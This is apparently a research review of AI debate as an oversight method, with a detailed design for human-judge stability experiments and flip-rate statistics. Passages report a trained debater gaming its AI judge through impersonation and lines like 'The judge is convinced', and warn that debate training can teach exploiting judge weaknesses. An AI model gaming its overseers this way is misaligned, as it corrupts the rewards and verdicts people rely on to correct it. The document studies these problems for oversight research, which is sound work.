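Checking may also explain the stability. In the three successful pairs, the judge tested claims for itself in at least 91% of the debates it got right. A judge that runs through the code should depend less on how the critic phrases an objection. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judge checked much less once a critic joined in. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, for example, the rate fell from 82% to 31%. Elasky and colleagues don't report how stable the verdicts were in those two pairs.

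The judge's instructions mattered more than the rebuttals. For one of the successful pairs, Elasky and colleagues wrote a prompt that encouraged scepticism, which made the judge reject many more correct programs without accepting noticeably fewer wrong ones. A simpler prompt reduced the measured advantage of debate, although the advantage remained significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a judge in the same pair of models that overruled both debaters because of a bug that did not exist. It wrote that a line would corrupt the end of a list, although the line above prevented this. It then worked through one example twice and got two different wrong results.

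Training can also teach a debater to add irrelevant text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers used an AI judge's verdicts to train a model called Alice. When Alice argued without an opponent, it learned tricks such as impersonation and remarks like "The judge is convinced". Training produced such remarks even though they are not evidence for the model's answer, which suggests that they helped it win.

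Having an opponent seems to reduce the accuracy lost when the judge is weaker. When the researchers weakened the judge, accuracy depended more on the length of the exchange. With a reply from Bob and a rebuttal from Alice, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was with Bob's reply alone.

### A trial of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models for prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities for Alice's subclaims. Alice and Bob both started as Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They debated questions from QuALITY, and larger models replaced the human judge.

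Training did not work. With the one-billion-parameter models, Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%. Alice's average reward remained mostly below zero, and she behaved almost the same as before training. The larger models did no better. In a transcript that Guan and Hou reproduce, Alice's first subclaim doesn't represent the claim it should support, and the next subclaim has little to do with the first. Bob's probabilities stay close to 50% throughout, even though he has access to the passage.

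Guan and Hou list stable decompositions among the theoretical assumptions that failed in practice, but they checked whether subclaims stayed on topic and didn't measure ρ-stability. If a subclaim has no logical connection to the claim above it, even a correct answer to the subclaim doesn't settle that claim, so the argument fails whether or not it is stable.

They also asked the judge models for several opinions on each final subclaim and took the majority opinion, which they say reflects the stability requirement. But voting makes the judge's answers more reliable without making the argument built on them more stable.

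The trial therefore provides no evidence that instability causes prover-estimator debate to fail. Weak models and a noisy reward are more likely explanations. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, meaning that ordinary training doesn't lead models of any size to the equilibrium in the theory. They may be right, but their experiment can't establish it. They acknowledge that they used small models, shallow debates and limited computing power, and training their largest model for 120 rounds took four days.

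The abstract also claims that the models converged either on strategies that exploit Bob's weaknesses or on uninformative equilibria. But Alice hardly changed, so it seems more accurate to say that she never learned to play.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

An experimenter can ask an AI judge the same question thousands of times at little cost, each time with no memory of its earlier answers. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 AI decisions alongside 507 human decisions. If AI judges changed their verdicts for the same reasons as people, stability experiments would be much cheaper.

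Carro and colleagues found that people became more accurate after reading a debate, but AI judges responded very differently from one another to the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not statistically significant.

Part of the difference is that the AI judges knew more at the start. People began at 41% accuracy, which left more room for improvement. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues told half the AI judges to hold a mistaken belief about the general subject, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained ten points from debate and GPT-4o gained seven, closer to the 16-point gain for people. Claude Sonnet 4 still gained nothing, so an experimenter could reach opposite conclusions about whether debate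 helps by choosing a different model.

Groups of people and panels of AI judges also differed. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. The same procedure brought no significant improvement for panels of AI judges.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, because people and AI models judged the same perturbations.

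| Debate | People who chose the first speaker | AI verdicts for the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 38% (9 of 24) |
| New style for the first speaker | 67% | 65% (125 of 192) |
| New style for the second speaker | 50% | 15% (28 of 192) |

Human and AI judges both favoured the first speaker more when that speaker had the new style than when the second speaker had it. This shift was 8.6 points among people and about 25 points among AI judges, measured the same way. Some of that gap is because the debates were selected for having already swayed at least one model, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI judges are three times as easy to sway. In the original debates, most people sided with the first speaker, but most AI verdicts went to the second.

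The AI judges also differed greatly from one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on four of the 64 altered debates, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 24. Newer or larger models weren't always steadier, since GPT-5.4 changed 23 verdicts and GPT-4.1 Mini changed 16. Given this variation, experimenters can't treat AI judges in general as a substitute for people and would have to show that a particular model resembles them.

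Liu and colleagues planned to test whether human and AI judges differed, but left this test out of their final analysis. The most useful question is whether the particular debates that sway AI judges also sway people. Their data could not have settled this, because they assigned only about five people to each altered debate, so one person's verdict could change that debate's result by 20 percentage points.

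Using AI judges to select the debates creates another problem. Before showing any rewordings to people, Liu and colleagues discarded those that had no effect on any of the six models. AI judges can suggest rewordings worth testing, but some of the discarded ones might have changed human verdicts.

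## Designing an experiment with human subjects

UK AISI asks researchers to work on designing human studies of oversight protocols and to run small trials that will improve later work. The drug debate is simple enough to illustrate such a study. The hypothetical study below would mainly measure how often a person's verdict on a single drug trial changes when only the wording changes.

### Choosing the questions

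The experimenter needs to know the correct answer to tell whether a changed verdict was a mistake or a correction. Real drug trials make poor test questions because experts disagree about many of them and some judges will have read about the famous ones. The experimenter could instead invent 16 trials and plant a serious flaw in half of them. Carro and colleagues similarly limited prior knowledge by choosing ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each subject.

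As in the debate over study 41, the judge reads a summary and a paragraph from each debater, then gives a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100.

Many of the trials should be close calls, where wording has the most effect. To find them, the experimenter asks a pilot group to judge a larger set of candidate trials. The experimenter keeps eight that split the group about evenly, four that about three-quarters judged the same way, and four on which nearly everyone agreed. The pilot group shouldn't be too small. With ten judges, a trial that 75% of people would accept gets six or fewer yeses about 22% of the time, so the experimenter could easily mistake it for a close call.

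The experimenter should also report results separately for each level of difficulty. Half the trials here are close calls by design, and nobody knows how common close calls would be in a real debate.

### What to change

In the simplest version, the experimenter changes a single question by editing only the summary of study 41, so any difference in verdicts comes from the edit or from the judge's own inconsistency. This design resembles the last step of a recursive debate, but it can't show whether Bob would have pointed out a misleading phrase or whether the new wording would have led the debaters to a different question.

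With a frozen transcript, the judge reads a whole debate in which the experimenter has edited one side's turns. This tests whether the effect persists when the judge has many other arguments to consider. However, the other side's replies may no longer fit the edited turns. Liu and colleagues used this design for their detective stories and had a language model write each rebuttal to a fixed statement of the opponent's point rather than to the opponent's actual words. The rebuttals therefore still made sense after the edits, but they could not object to the new style.

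The third option is to restart the debate from the edited point, using saved copies of the AI debaters. This captures both the corrections an opponent would make and any later effects of the edit. But AI debaters rarely produce the same text twice, so the experimenter would need to compare perhaps 20 runs from that point with the edit and 20 without it. Even then, a difference between the two sets could come from the debaters, the judge or both.

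A sensible experiment would begin with single questions, which require few resources, and then restart debates only for the edits that had the largest effects. The restarted debates would show whether an opponent can cancel those effects.

### Writing and checking the rewordings

The experiment needs rewordings of several sizes. For study 41, a small rewording gives the number of patients who did not improve instead of the number who did. A medium one also reorders a paragraph, and a large one rewrites the whole summary. The experimenter fixes the size of each rewording before seeing any verdicts.

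People and language models can easily change a text's meaning by accident when they reword it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges with edited scientific claims. They first asked three people to compare 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the edit. They kept a type of edit only if the three agreed at least 75% of the time, a threshold set in advance. Changes to formatting, tone and word order passed, with agreement of 97% or more. Two ways of making a sentence longer failed, with agreement of 69% and 40%.

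Part of the problem was that the language model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the original did not. Most annotators thought the claim had changed in 67% of one batch of 46 padded sentences. An automatic filter for such phrases cut this to 11%, but one of the three annotators still thought that explaining a name changed what a sentence claimed. Of the 190 edits meant to be harmless, only 96 remained at the end of the process.

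In the drug study, at least three people who know clinical trials should compare each pair and say whether either version gives a better reason to accept the trial. A few pairs should contain real differences, so that "no difference" isn't always the right answer. The people who compare the pairs should not also be judges.

Some mistakes will still get through, so the experimenter should repeat the main analysis using only the rewordings on which all the raters agreed. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a similar check on AI judges. When a language model rewrote answers in an angry tone, GPT-5.6 without reasoning kept its verdict only 9% of the time. The figure was also 9% for the rewrites that the researchers had audited, so faulty rewriting can't explain the effect.

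### Two controls

The study must show some judges the identical item twice, because people contradict themselves even when nothing has changed. The rate at which they do this, the baseline flip rate, can't be taken from another study. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes four AI judges that each assessed the same items ten times, with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. The flip rate was 0.13% for the steadiest judge and between 5% and 10% for the least steady. If the baseline varies this much among AI judges doing the same task, it could easily vary between two groups of people doing different tasks.

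The other control is a small edit that should change the verdict. Suppose that in the summary of study 41, 48 of 80 patients improved on the drug and 30 of 80 on a placebo. Changing 30 to 46 removes nearly all the evidence that the drug works. For trials with a planted flaw, the edit can repair the flaw instead.

The test needs both harmless edits and important ones, because otherwise a judge could pass by ignoring every edit or by reversing after every edit. The seven AI judges tested by Chen and colleagues kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits on average, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that should have mattered. They looked reliable mainly because they rarely reacted to small edits of either kind.

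The edit that should change the verdict must be about as small as the rewordings. AI judges are much better at noticing blatant changes than small ones. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median AI judge from 2026 reacted to 93% of responses into which the researchers had inserted a fallacy. Noticing a blatant change would show that the judges were reading, but not that they could detect a difference of the size being tested.

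The two controls also have to be read together. Let $b$ be the share of important edits that judges overlook and $r$ the baseline flip rate. A verdict stays the same if the judge overlooks the edit and doesn't waver, or notices it and wavers back. If chance reversals are equally common in both cases, the share of unchanged verdicts is

$$b(1-r) + (1-b)r.$$

If judges reverse their verdict on 10% of identical items and keep it after 20% of important edits, then $b$ is 12.5%, not 20%. The calculation should include only judges whose first verdict was right, because a judge who wrongly rejected study 41 has no reason to change that verdict when the evidence gets worse.

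### Who sees which version

The experimenter can show both versions to the same judges or show each version to a different group. Using the same judges is more precise because differences in how strict they are cancel out. It is also the only way to see whether an individual judge's answer changes. If a rewording moves one judge in ten from yes to no and another one in ten from no to yes, two separate groups will show the same share of yeses.

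Reversed verdicts matter for training even when they cancel out on average, because each verdict could serve as a reward. In *OSReward* (2026), AI judges assessed how well other AI systems had used a computer. Giving the judges a different selection of screenshots changed their accuracy by less than half a percentage point but reversed 5% to 7% of individual verdicts. That range is not adjusted for the judges' ordinary inconsistency.

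However, a judge who sees both versions may remember the first. If people recognise an identical page more easily than a reworded one, memory would lower the baseline flip rate more than the rate for rewordings, making rewordings look worse than they are. A judge might also notice the two wordings, guess the purpose of the study and try to be consistent, which would make rewordings look harmless. The psychiatrist Martin Orne warned in 1962 that people in experiments often work out what the experimenter expects and act accordingly. Carro and colleagues showed each person only one debate to keep one debate from affecting another.

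The drug study can make both comparisons if judges come twice, two weeks apart. Four groups of judges see all 16 trials on each visit, in the versions shown here.

| Judges | Trials 1–4 | Trials 5–8 | Trials 9–12 | Trials 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Original, then original | Original, then reworded | Reworded, then original | Original, then new evidence |
| Group B | Original, then reworded | Reworded, then original | Original, then new evidence | Original, then original |
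| Group C | Reworded, then original | Original, then new evidence | Original, then original | Original, then reworded |
| Group D | Original, then new evidence | Original, then original | Original, then reworded | Reworded, then original |

Each set of trials and each group of judges goes through all four treatments, so an unusually strict group or an unusually hard set can't by itself produce a false effect of wording. Each set should contain two close calls, one moderate trial and one clear one. A computer chooses the size of each rewording at random and shuffles the order of the trials on each visit.

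On the first visit, one group sees the reworded version of each trial and the other three see the original, so memory can't affect a comparison between them. If the average effect of rewording is much larger or smaller when the same judges see both versions than it is in this comparison, memory or guessing is a likely reason. The experimenter should wait until the end of the second visit to ask which trials the judges recognised and what they thought the study was about, because asking earlier would reveal the study's purpose.

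### Searching for the worst wordings

Testing only randomly chosen rewordings is likely to understate the danger. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that, with current models and protocols, debate training will by default teach debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrict them. An experiment should therefore also look for the rewordings that do the most damage.

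Suppose the experimenter writes 20 rewordings of the summary of study 41, shows each one to 25 judges and picks the one that gets the most yeses. This procedure would seem to find a powerful rewording even if none of them had any effect. If half of all people accept the trial however the summary is worded, the chosen rewording will still appear, by chance, to raise acceptance by about 19 percentage points.

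The solution is to use the first group of judges only for the search. A fresh group then judges the original, the winning rewording and a randomly chosen rewording of the same size, with each person seeing one of the three. The experimenter estimates the effect from the fresh group's verdicts alone. Comparing the winning rewording with the random one shows how much the search added. To claim that a whole style is persuasive, such as ending every paragraph with a confident sentence, the experimenter also needs new trials in the final test.

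New raters should check the winning rewording especially carefully. If the first raters missed a change of meaning in five of 100 approved rewordings, each of those five is more likely to win than most of the others.

The result will depend on how hard the experimenter searches for rewordings, so they should report the number of candidate rewordings and judges. They should search equally hard for rewordings that favour the true answer and rewordings that favour the false one, to show whether persuasive wording helps dishonesty more than honesty. A language model could write thousands of candidates and AI judges could screen them first, as long as people still judge some of the rejected ones.

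### Shifting the probabilities of subclaims

ρ-stability is about errors in subclaims, not about wording, so it needs a separate test. When an argument is in prose, a person has to decide what the subclaims add up to, and an experiment can measure how far that person's answer moves.

In the simplest design, one group of judges reads an argument with five subclaims, each with a stated probability of 98%, and estimates the probability of the larger claim. Another group does the same with every stated probability lowered to 96%. Changing all five together matches the definition used by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which puts the same limit on every subclaim's error. The experimenter tells both groups that the subclaims are independent, so each version of the argument has one correct answer.

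Half the judges in each group see an argument whose conclusion requires all five subclaims to be true, as in a proof, and the other half see one that requires any three, as in a vote. Li and colleagues contrast the same two kinds of rule.

| Larger claim is true if | Correct answer at 98% | Correct answer at 96% | Fall | ρ if all five are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five subclaims are true | 90.4% | 81.5% | 8.9 points | 5 |
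| At least three are true | 99.99% | 99.94% | 0.05 points | 1.7 |

A human counterpart of ρ is the fall in the judges' answers divided by the two-point shift. For a perfect reasoner, this ratio would be about 4.4 in the first row and close to zero in the second. Both are below ρ, which assumes that errors combine in the most damaging way. To test that case for the first row, the instructions could say that at most one subclaim is ever false. The correct answers would then be 90% and 80%, a fall of exactly five times the shift.

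A judge who averages the five probabilities would lower their answer by two points in both rows, which is far too little in the first and about 40 times too much in the second. The first mistake seems likely, since the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel found in 1973 that people tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. On a long proof, this judge's answers would look stable but be badly wrong. If a proof has 50 independent steps, each with a 98% chance of being correct, the average is 98%, but the chance that the whole proof is correct is only 36%. The experimenter should therefore compare judges' answers with the correct one and not treat a small change in a judge's answer as a success.

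People often round their estimates, so a two-point shift may disappear. The study should also include larger shifts, such as from 98% to 90%, which lowers the correct answer in the first row to 59%. To choose a realistic shift, the experimenter could use a procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend for AI debates. Two models go through an argument step by step and estimate the probability that each claim is true, and researchers compare their estimates. The usual gap between the models would be a reasonable shift to test.

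A further test would show whether Bob's probability anchors the judge in prover-estimator debate. Some judges would see that he gives study 41 a probability of 90%, some would see 60%, and the rest would see no number. If seeing his number pulls the judge towards it, Bob will lose less for his mistakes than he should.

### Recruiting, training and paying judges

The judges need enough training to understand the question. Liu and colleagues gave people a comprehension check and a practice round with immediate feedback, and set a minimum reading time for each turn of the debate. They excluded 31 of 400 people for failing a later check on the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. Exclusions like these are reasonable, but they probably remove some of the least consistent judges, so the experimenter should report the flip rate with and without them.

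Training might also make judges more stable. In Liu and colleagues' study, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. Physical evidence may have been a better guide, or more careful people may have tended to mention it. To find out, the experimenter could give a random half of the judges a checklist before they answer, with questions about randomisation, the comparison group and missing patients. This would be one of the tests UK AISI has asked for on different ways to organise human judgement on subclaims.

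Carro and colleagues asked judges for an answer before and after the debate, which let them separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already believed. In a study of stability, however, judges who have committed to an answer may stick to it and so appear more stable than they would otherwise be, so only some of them should have to answer in advance.

Payment should reward correct answers and never consistency, because rewarding consistency would encourage people to remember their earlier answers. The 50-cent bonus in Liu and colleagues' study came on top of a base payment of \$4.50. A larger bonus might make people read more carefully but probably wouldn't remove the effects of wording. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in 1999 and found that incentives often improved performance on tasks where effort helps. However, they found no replicated study in which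 higher pay alone had eliminated violations of rational choice.

### Panels of judges

UK AISI also asks whether pooling several people's judgements would help. The experimenter can test majority voting without recruiting anyone else, by grouping individual verdicts into panels of three afterwards. Pooling can increase or reduce the effect of wording, depending on the question. If a rewording lowers the chance that one judge says yes from 90% to 80%, the chance that a panel of three votes yes falls less, from 97% to 90%. But if it lowers one judge's chance from 60% to 50%, the panel's chance falls more, from 65% to 50%. Voting averages out random disagreement, so a bias that the judges share has more effect on the panel's verdict when the question is a close call.

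A separate experiment should test how discussion among participants affects stability. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy was almost the same before people discussed the debate (63%) and after (62%), but they didn't measure the effect on stability. Everyone in a group should read the same version of the debate, and the analysis should treat each group as one unit because its members influence one another.

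### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. It matters here because the experimenter makes many choices that could raise or lower the flip rate, such as which rewordings count as harmless and which judges count as careless. The plan should settle these choices and name one main outcome.

The plan also has to be specific. Liu and colleagues' plan said that they would exclude people who failed certain checks but didn't say what the checks were, and they later added the limit on reading speed. They also cut the planned bonus from a dollar to 50 cents for budgetary reasons. They disclosed these changes, so readers can take them into account. A small pilot, with its data kept out of the main results, would reveal many such problems before the plan becomes public.

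### Can volunteers stand in for expert judges?

One could object that results from volunteers who spend two minutes on an invented drug trial are weak evidence about how experts would oversee important AI work. Experts know more, care more about the outcome and can look things up. They would also judge many debates, so they could learn the debaters' tricks, although the debaters could learn the experts' habits too.

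The short task is a less serious part of the objection than the volunteers' lack of expertise, because briefly judging one study is close to what a judge does in recursive debate. A specialist in clinical trials may see at once that a reworded summary describes the same result, or may notice a difference between "efficacy" and "effectiveness" that a volunteer would miss.

But presentation still affects experts in some ways. In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 American magistrate judges on short written problems. The judges seemed somewhat less susceptible to framing than other people but were just as susceptible to anchoring. This suggests that results from volunteers will carry over to experts for some kinds of perturbation but not others.

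The experimenter can test whether volunteers can stand in for clinical trial specialists by giving a smaller group of specialists some of the same items. These should include both rewordings that had no effect on volunteers and rewordings that had large effects, because a specialist might react to a technical term that volunteers ignored. If the specialists' verdicts change about as often, volunteers are a reasonable substitute for questions of this kind. If the specialists' verdicts change much less often, the volunteers' flip rate makes the protocol look less stable than it would be with specialist judges, though a trained debater might still find rewordings that change specialists' verdicts.

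## Measuring flips against ordinary inconsistency

Suppose that in the drug study, judges who see both wordings of a summary give opposite verdicts 24% of the time. The rewording didn't necessarily cause most of those flips. If a judge is right 90% of the time and judges the same page twice, making independent mistakes, the two verdicts differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%.$$

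Three-quarters of the flips would then have happened without the rewording. The excess flip rate, here 6 percentage points, is the flip rate for reworded items minus the baseline flip rate for identical ones.

### Choosing the right baseline

Experts also have high baseline flip rates on hard questions. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months without telling them they had seen the fingerprints before. The examiners changed about 10% of their decisions on prints from the same finger and 14% on prints from different fingers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges each changed their verdict about 14% of the time when asked to compare the same pair of answers again.

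Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show how easy it is to mistake this inconsistency for an effect. They tested whether an AI agent's medical decisions depended on the patient's demographic description. In a small pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but rerunning the identical case changed 5 of 24. Without the rerun, the 6 changes would have looked like evidence of bias. They later found that one prompt in the reference cases contained extra text, so even the control was not quite identical.

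They also derive what a flip rate measures. Let $p$ be the chance that a judge says yes to the original and $p'$ the chance that the same judge says yes to the reworded version. If the two verdicts are independent, the chance that they differ is

$$p(1-p') + p'(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2p'(1-p')\big] + (p'-p)^2.$$

The term in square brackets is the sum of the two wordings' baseline flip rates, so half of it is their average. The rewording adds only the square of the shift it causes to that average.

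Measuring the baseline on the original wording alone can hide a large effect. Suppose a rewording raises the chance of a yes from 60% to 80%. Two runs of the original wording differ 48% of the time, but verdicts on the two wordings differ only 44% of the time, so the excess is minus four points. The baseline for the new wording is 32%, so the average of the two baselines is 40%. Using that average gives an excess of plus four points, or 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 change in probability.

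The drug study has this problem because the original is the only version its judges see twice. The experimenter can fix this without recruiting anyone else by having a computer choose at random, for each judge and trial, which of the two wordings counts as the original. Each wording would then appear in about half of the identical pairs.

Squaring also makes small shifts hard to see. A rewording that shifts everyone's chance of a yes by ten points adds only one point to the flip rate. From the flip rate alone, an excess of six points could mean that the wording completely decides the verdict in 6% of cases, or that it shifts the chance of a yes by 50 points in 24% of cases.

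### Flips and net shifts

A flip rate also doesn't show which way the verdicts changed. The net shift, which is the change in the share of yes verdicts, shows the overall direction. The table shows invented results for 400 verdict pairs of each kind.

| Second version | Yes to no | No to yes | Flip rate | Excess | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 36 | 36 | 18% | – | 0 |
| Rewording A | 48 | 48 | 24% | 6 points | 0 |
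| Rewording B | 60 | 36 | 24% | 6 points | −6 points |
| Rewording C | 46 | 26 | 18% | 0 | −5 points |

McNemar's test checks for a net shift. If $b$ verdicts change from yes to no and $c$ change from no to yes, it calculates

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Rewording B gives 6.0. Rewording A gives exactly zero, even though it makes verdicts less stable by the same amount. Rewording C has no excess flips at all but gives 5.6, because it has pushed the usual number of flips mostly in one direction. An experimenter who looked only at flip rates would miss C, and one who looked only at McNemar's test would miss A.

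Rewording A can do harm even though its effects cancel out on average. A debater who could predict which judges it would persuade could use it only with those judges. Some of its flips may also depend on the trial. If it makes judges more likely to accept false claims in half the trials and less likely to accept true claims in the other half, the two effects can cancel out in the total, even though both make the verdicts less accurate. So the experimenter should also count how many verdicts moved away from the correct answer and how many moved towards it.

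*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) splits flips in a similar way. AI judges decided whether a text was biased, first without noise and then with noise added. The researchers counted changes from neutral to biased and from biased to neutral separately, and tested whether the two were equally common. An unequal split shows that the noise made the judges more or less likely to call a text biased, as well as less consistent.

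Recording confidence also helps, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show the size of a change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines a dataset in which one person rated the same AI answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, by contrast, repeated ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

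### How many judgements the experiment needs

Suppose the true flip rates are 18% for identical items and 24% for reworded ones. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of pairs of verdicts needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and so

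$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1476 + 0.1824)}{0.06^2} \approx 719.$$

Each pair consists of two verdicts by the same judge. The number depends heavily on both rates.

| Baseline flip rate | Flip rate after rewording | Pairs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 30% | 195 |
| 18% | 24% | 719 |
| 18% | 20% | 6,036 |
| 5% | 11% | 317 |

In the last row, the same six-point excess is much easier to detect because the judges are more consistent, so training judges and writing clear questions can greatly reduce the amount of recruiting needed.

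The formula assumes that every pair is independent. A careless judge flips more often than a careful one, so ten pairs from one person provide less information than ten pairs from ten people. If each judge contributes $m$ pairs and the correlation between the same judge's pairs is $r$, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)r.$$

With ten pairs per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45 and the experiment needs about 1,043 pairs, or 105 judges, per group. In the drug study, each judge supplies four identical pairs, so the factor is 1.15 and about 207 judges would be enough to measure the baseline. They would also supply twice as many reworded pairs as identical ones. The study may need somewhat fewer judges, because the same people judge both kinds of pair and differences in their carelessness partly cancel out.

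Detecting a net shift takes far fewer pairs than detecting an excess flip rate, provided the rewording pushes everyone the same way. A uniform ten-point shift raises the flip rate only from 18% to 19%, and detecting that increase would take nearly 24,000 pairs per group. McNemar's test would need about 150 reworded pairs to detect the shift itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend testing direction and call flip rates a weak instrument for small effects. The excess flip rate is still needed to find effects that cancel out in the net shift.

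These calculations require an estimate of the baseline, and small pilots give poor estimates. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimated their agent's baseline at 13.6% from four cases and 8.7% from sixteen. The lower estimate raised the number of cases they would have planned for a larger audit from 184 to 289. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that people failed to repeat 32% of their choices, based on 75 comparisons. Even if those comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 21% to 43%.

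### Judges and questions are both samples

More judges can't make up for too few questions. Suppose the 16 invented drug trials have an average excess flip rate of six points, but the excess varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 12 points. With an unlimited number of judges, the experimenter would know the average for these 16 trials exactly. As an estimate for drug trials in general, it would still have a standard error of

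$$\frac{12}{\sqrt{16}} = 3 \text{ points},$$

and a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 12. Using 64 trials would halve the standard error. Liu and colleagues' experiment is similarly limited, since it used only four detective stories.

Variation this large is plausible because flips tend to cluster on a few questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran their agent ten times on each of 96 combinations of a medical case and a decision. The agent made the same decision every time in 75 combinations, so all the disagreement came from the other 21. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, one AI judge's flip rate was 56% on a single reasoning question, four times its average. (Flip rates can exceed 50% by chance when a judge answers only a few times.) Ulery and colleagues found that fingerprint examiners were very consistent on some pairs of prints and very inconsistent on others.

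The differences between judges may have a similar source. The AI judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable* had very different flip rates, but on the items where a judge's runs disagreed at all, the disagreement rate was about 34% to 40% for every judge. The less stable judges were inconsistent on many more items, but their runs were no more evenly split on each one.

A suitable analysis treats both the judges and the trials as random samples from larger populations. One version is

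$$\log\frac{P(\text{flip})}{1-P(\text{flip})} = \alpha + \beta x + u_j + v_i + w_i x.$$

Here $x$ is 1 for a reworded pair and 0 for an identical one, and $\beta$ is the average effect of rewording. The term $u_j$ allows judge $j$ to be unusually inconsistent, $v_i$ allows trial $i$ to be an unusually close call, and $w_i$ allows the rewording of that trial to matter more or less than average. The judge and trial terms are crossed random effects, because each judge sees many trials and many judges see each trial. Leaving out $w_i$ would amount to treating all rewordings as having the same effect, which would make $\beta$ look more certain than it is.

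Psychologists have had the same problem with experiments on reasoning. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that researchers who test people on a few syllogisms usually want to draw conclusions about syllogisms in general. Older methods could generalise over people or over syllogisms but not both, so researchers ran two separate analyses. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, note that most sample-size formulas don't cover designs that sample both people and items. For reaction-time experiments, they recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example 40 people who each respond to 40 items. That number doesn't transfer directly to flips, but the balance between people and items is a sensible guide.

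For the drug study, it would be better to write 64 trials and give each judge 16 of them than to give every judge the same 16. Ulery and colleagues spread their questions out in the same way, with each examiner judging 25 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. To estimate how many judges the drug study needs, the experimenter can simulate the whole study many times under this model and count how often the analysis detects the effect.

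### Showing that verdicts are stable

A statistically insignificant difference between the two flip rates does not show that the verdicts are stable. Suppose the experimenter collects only 200 pairs per group and finds 36 flips among the identical pairs and 44 among the reworded ones. The four-point difference isn't significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 12 points, so rewording could still cause many flips. Smaller and sloppier studies are more likely to produce an insignificant difference.

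To claim stability, the experimenter needs an equivalence test, which treats instability as the default assumption. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. They claim stability only if the data rule out any effect larger than the margin. If they chose the margin afterwards, they could look at the interval above, decide that 12 points was tolerable, and call the verdicts stable.

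A one-sided version of the test checks only the upper limit of the excess flip rate, because a rewording that makes judges more consistent is not a problem. With a baseline flip rate of 18% and a margin of five percentage points, this test needs about 730 independent pairs per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the excess is below the margin when the true excess is zero.

The experimenter has to rule out a net shift in both directions. The standard method is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. If 18% of verdicts flip, ruling out a shift of more than two percentage points either way would take about 3,850 reworded pairs.

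The experimenter should run both tests. A rewording could shift everyone's chance of a yes by 22 points and still produce an excess of less than five points, since the square of 0.22 is just under 0.05. The test on the net shift would catch that, and the test on the excess would catch large effects that go in opposite directions.

Any particular margin is also hard to justify. A margin of five points might be fine for a survey of how people read drug trials, but a recursive debate can magnify small errors in the judge's answers, so the margin should depend on how many wrong answers the protocol can tolerate.

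### From flips to errors

Flips provide some information about accuracy even when nobody knows the correct answers. If a question has one correct answer and the rewording preserves its meaning, then exactly one of the two verdicts in a flip is wrong. The error rate, averaged over the two wordings, must therefore be at least half the flip rate:

$$\text{average error rate} \geq \frac{\text{flip rate}}{2}.$$

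A flip rate of 24% means that at least 12% of the verdicts are wrong. This bound uses the raw flip rate rather than the excess, because one of the two verdicts in a flip is wrong whether the wording or ordinary inconsistency caused the change.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) uses a similar limit for AI models that answer multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. With $K$ options and accuracy $A$, the flip rate is at most $K(1-A)$. Models with lower flip rates also tended to be more accurate, even where this limit had no effect, so frequent flips may be a useful warning of low accuracy when no answer key is available.

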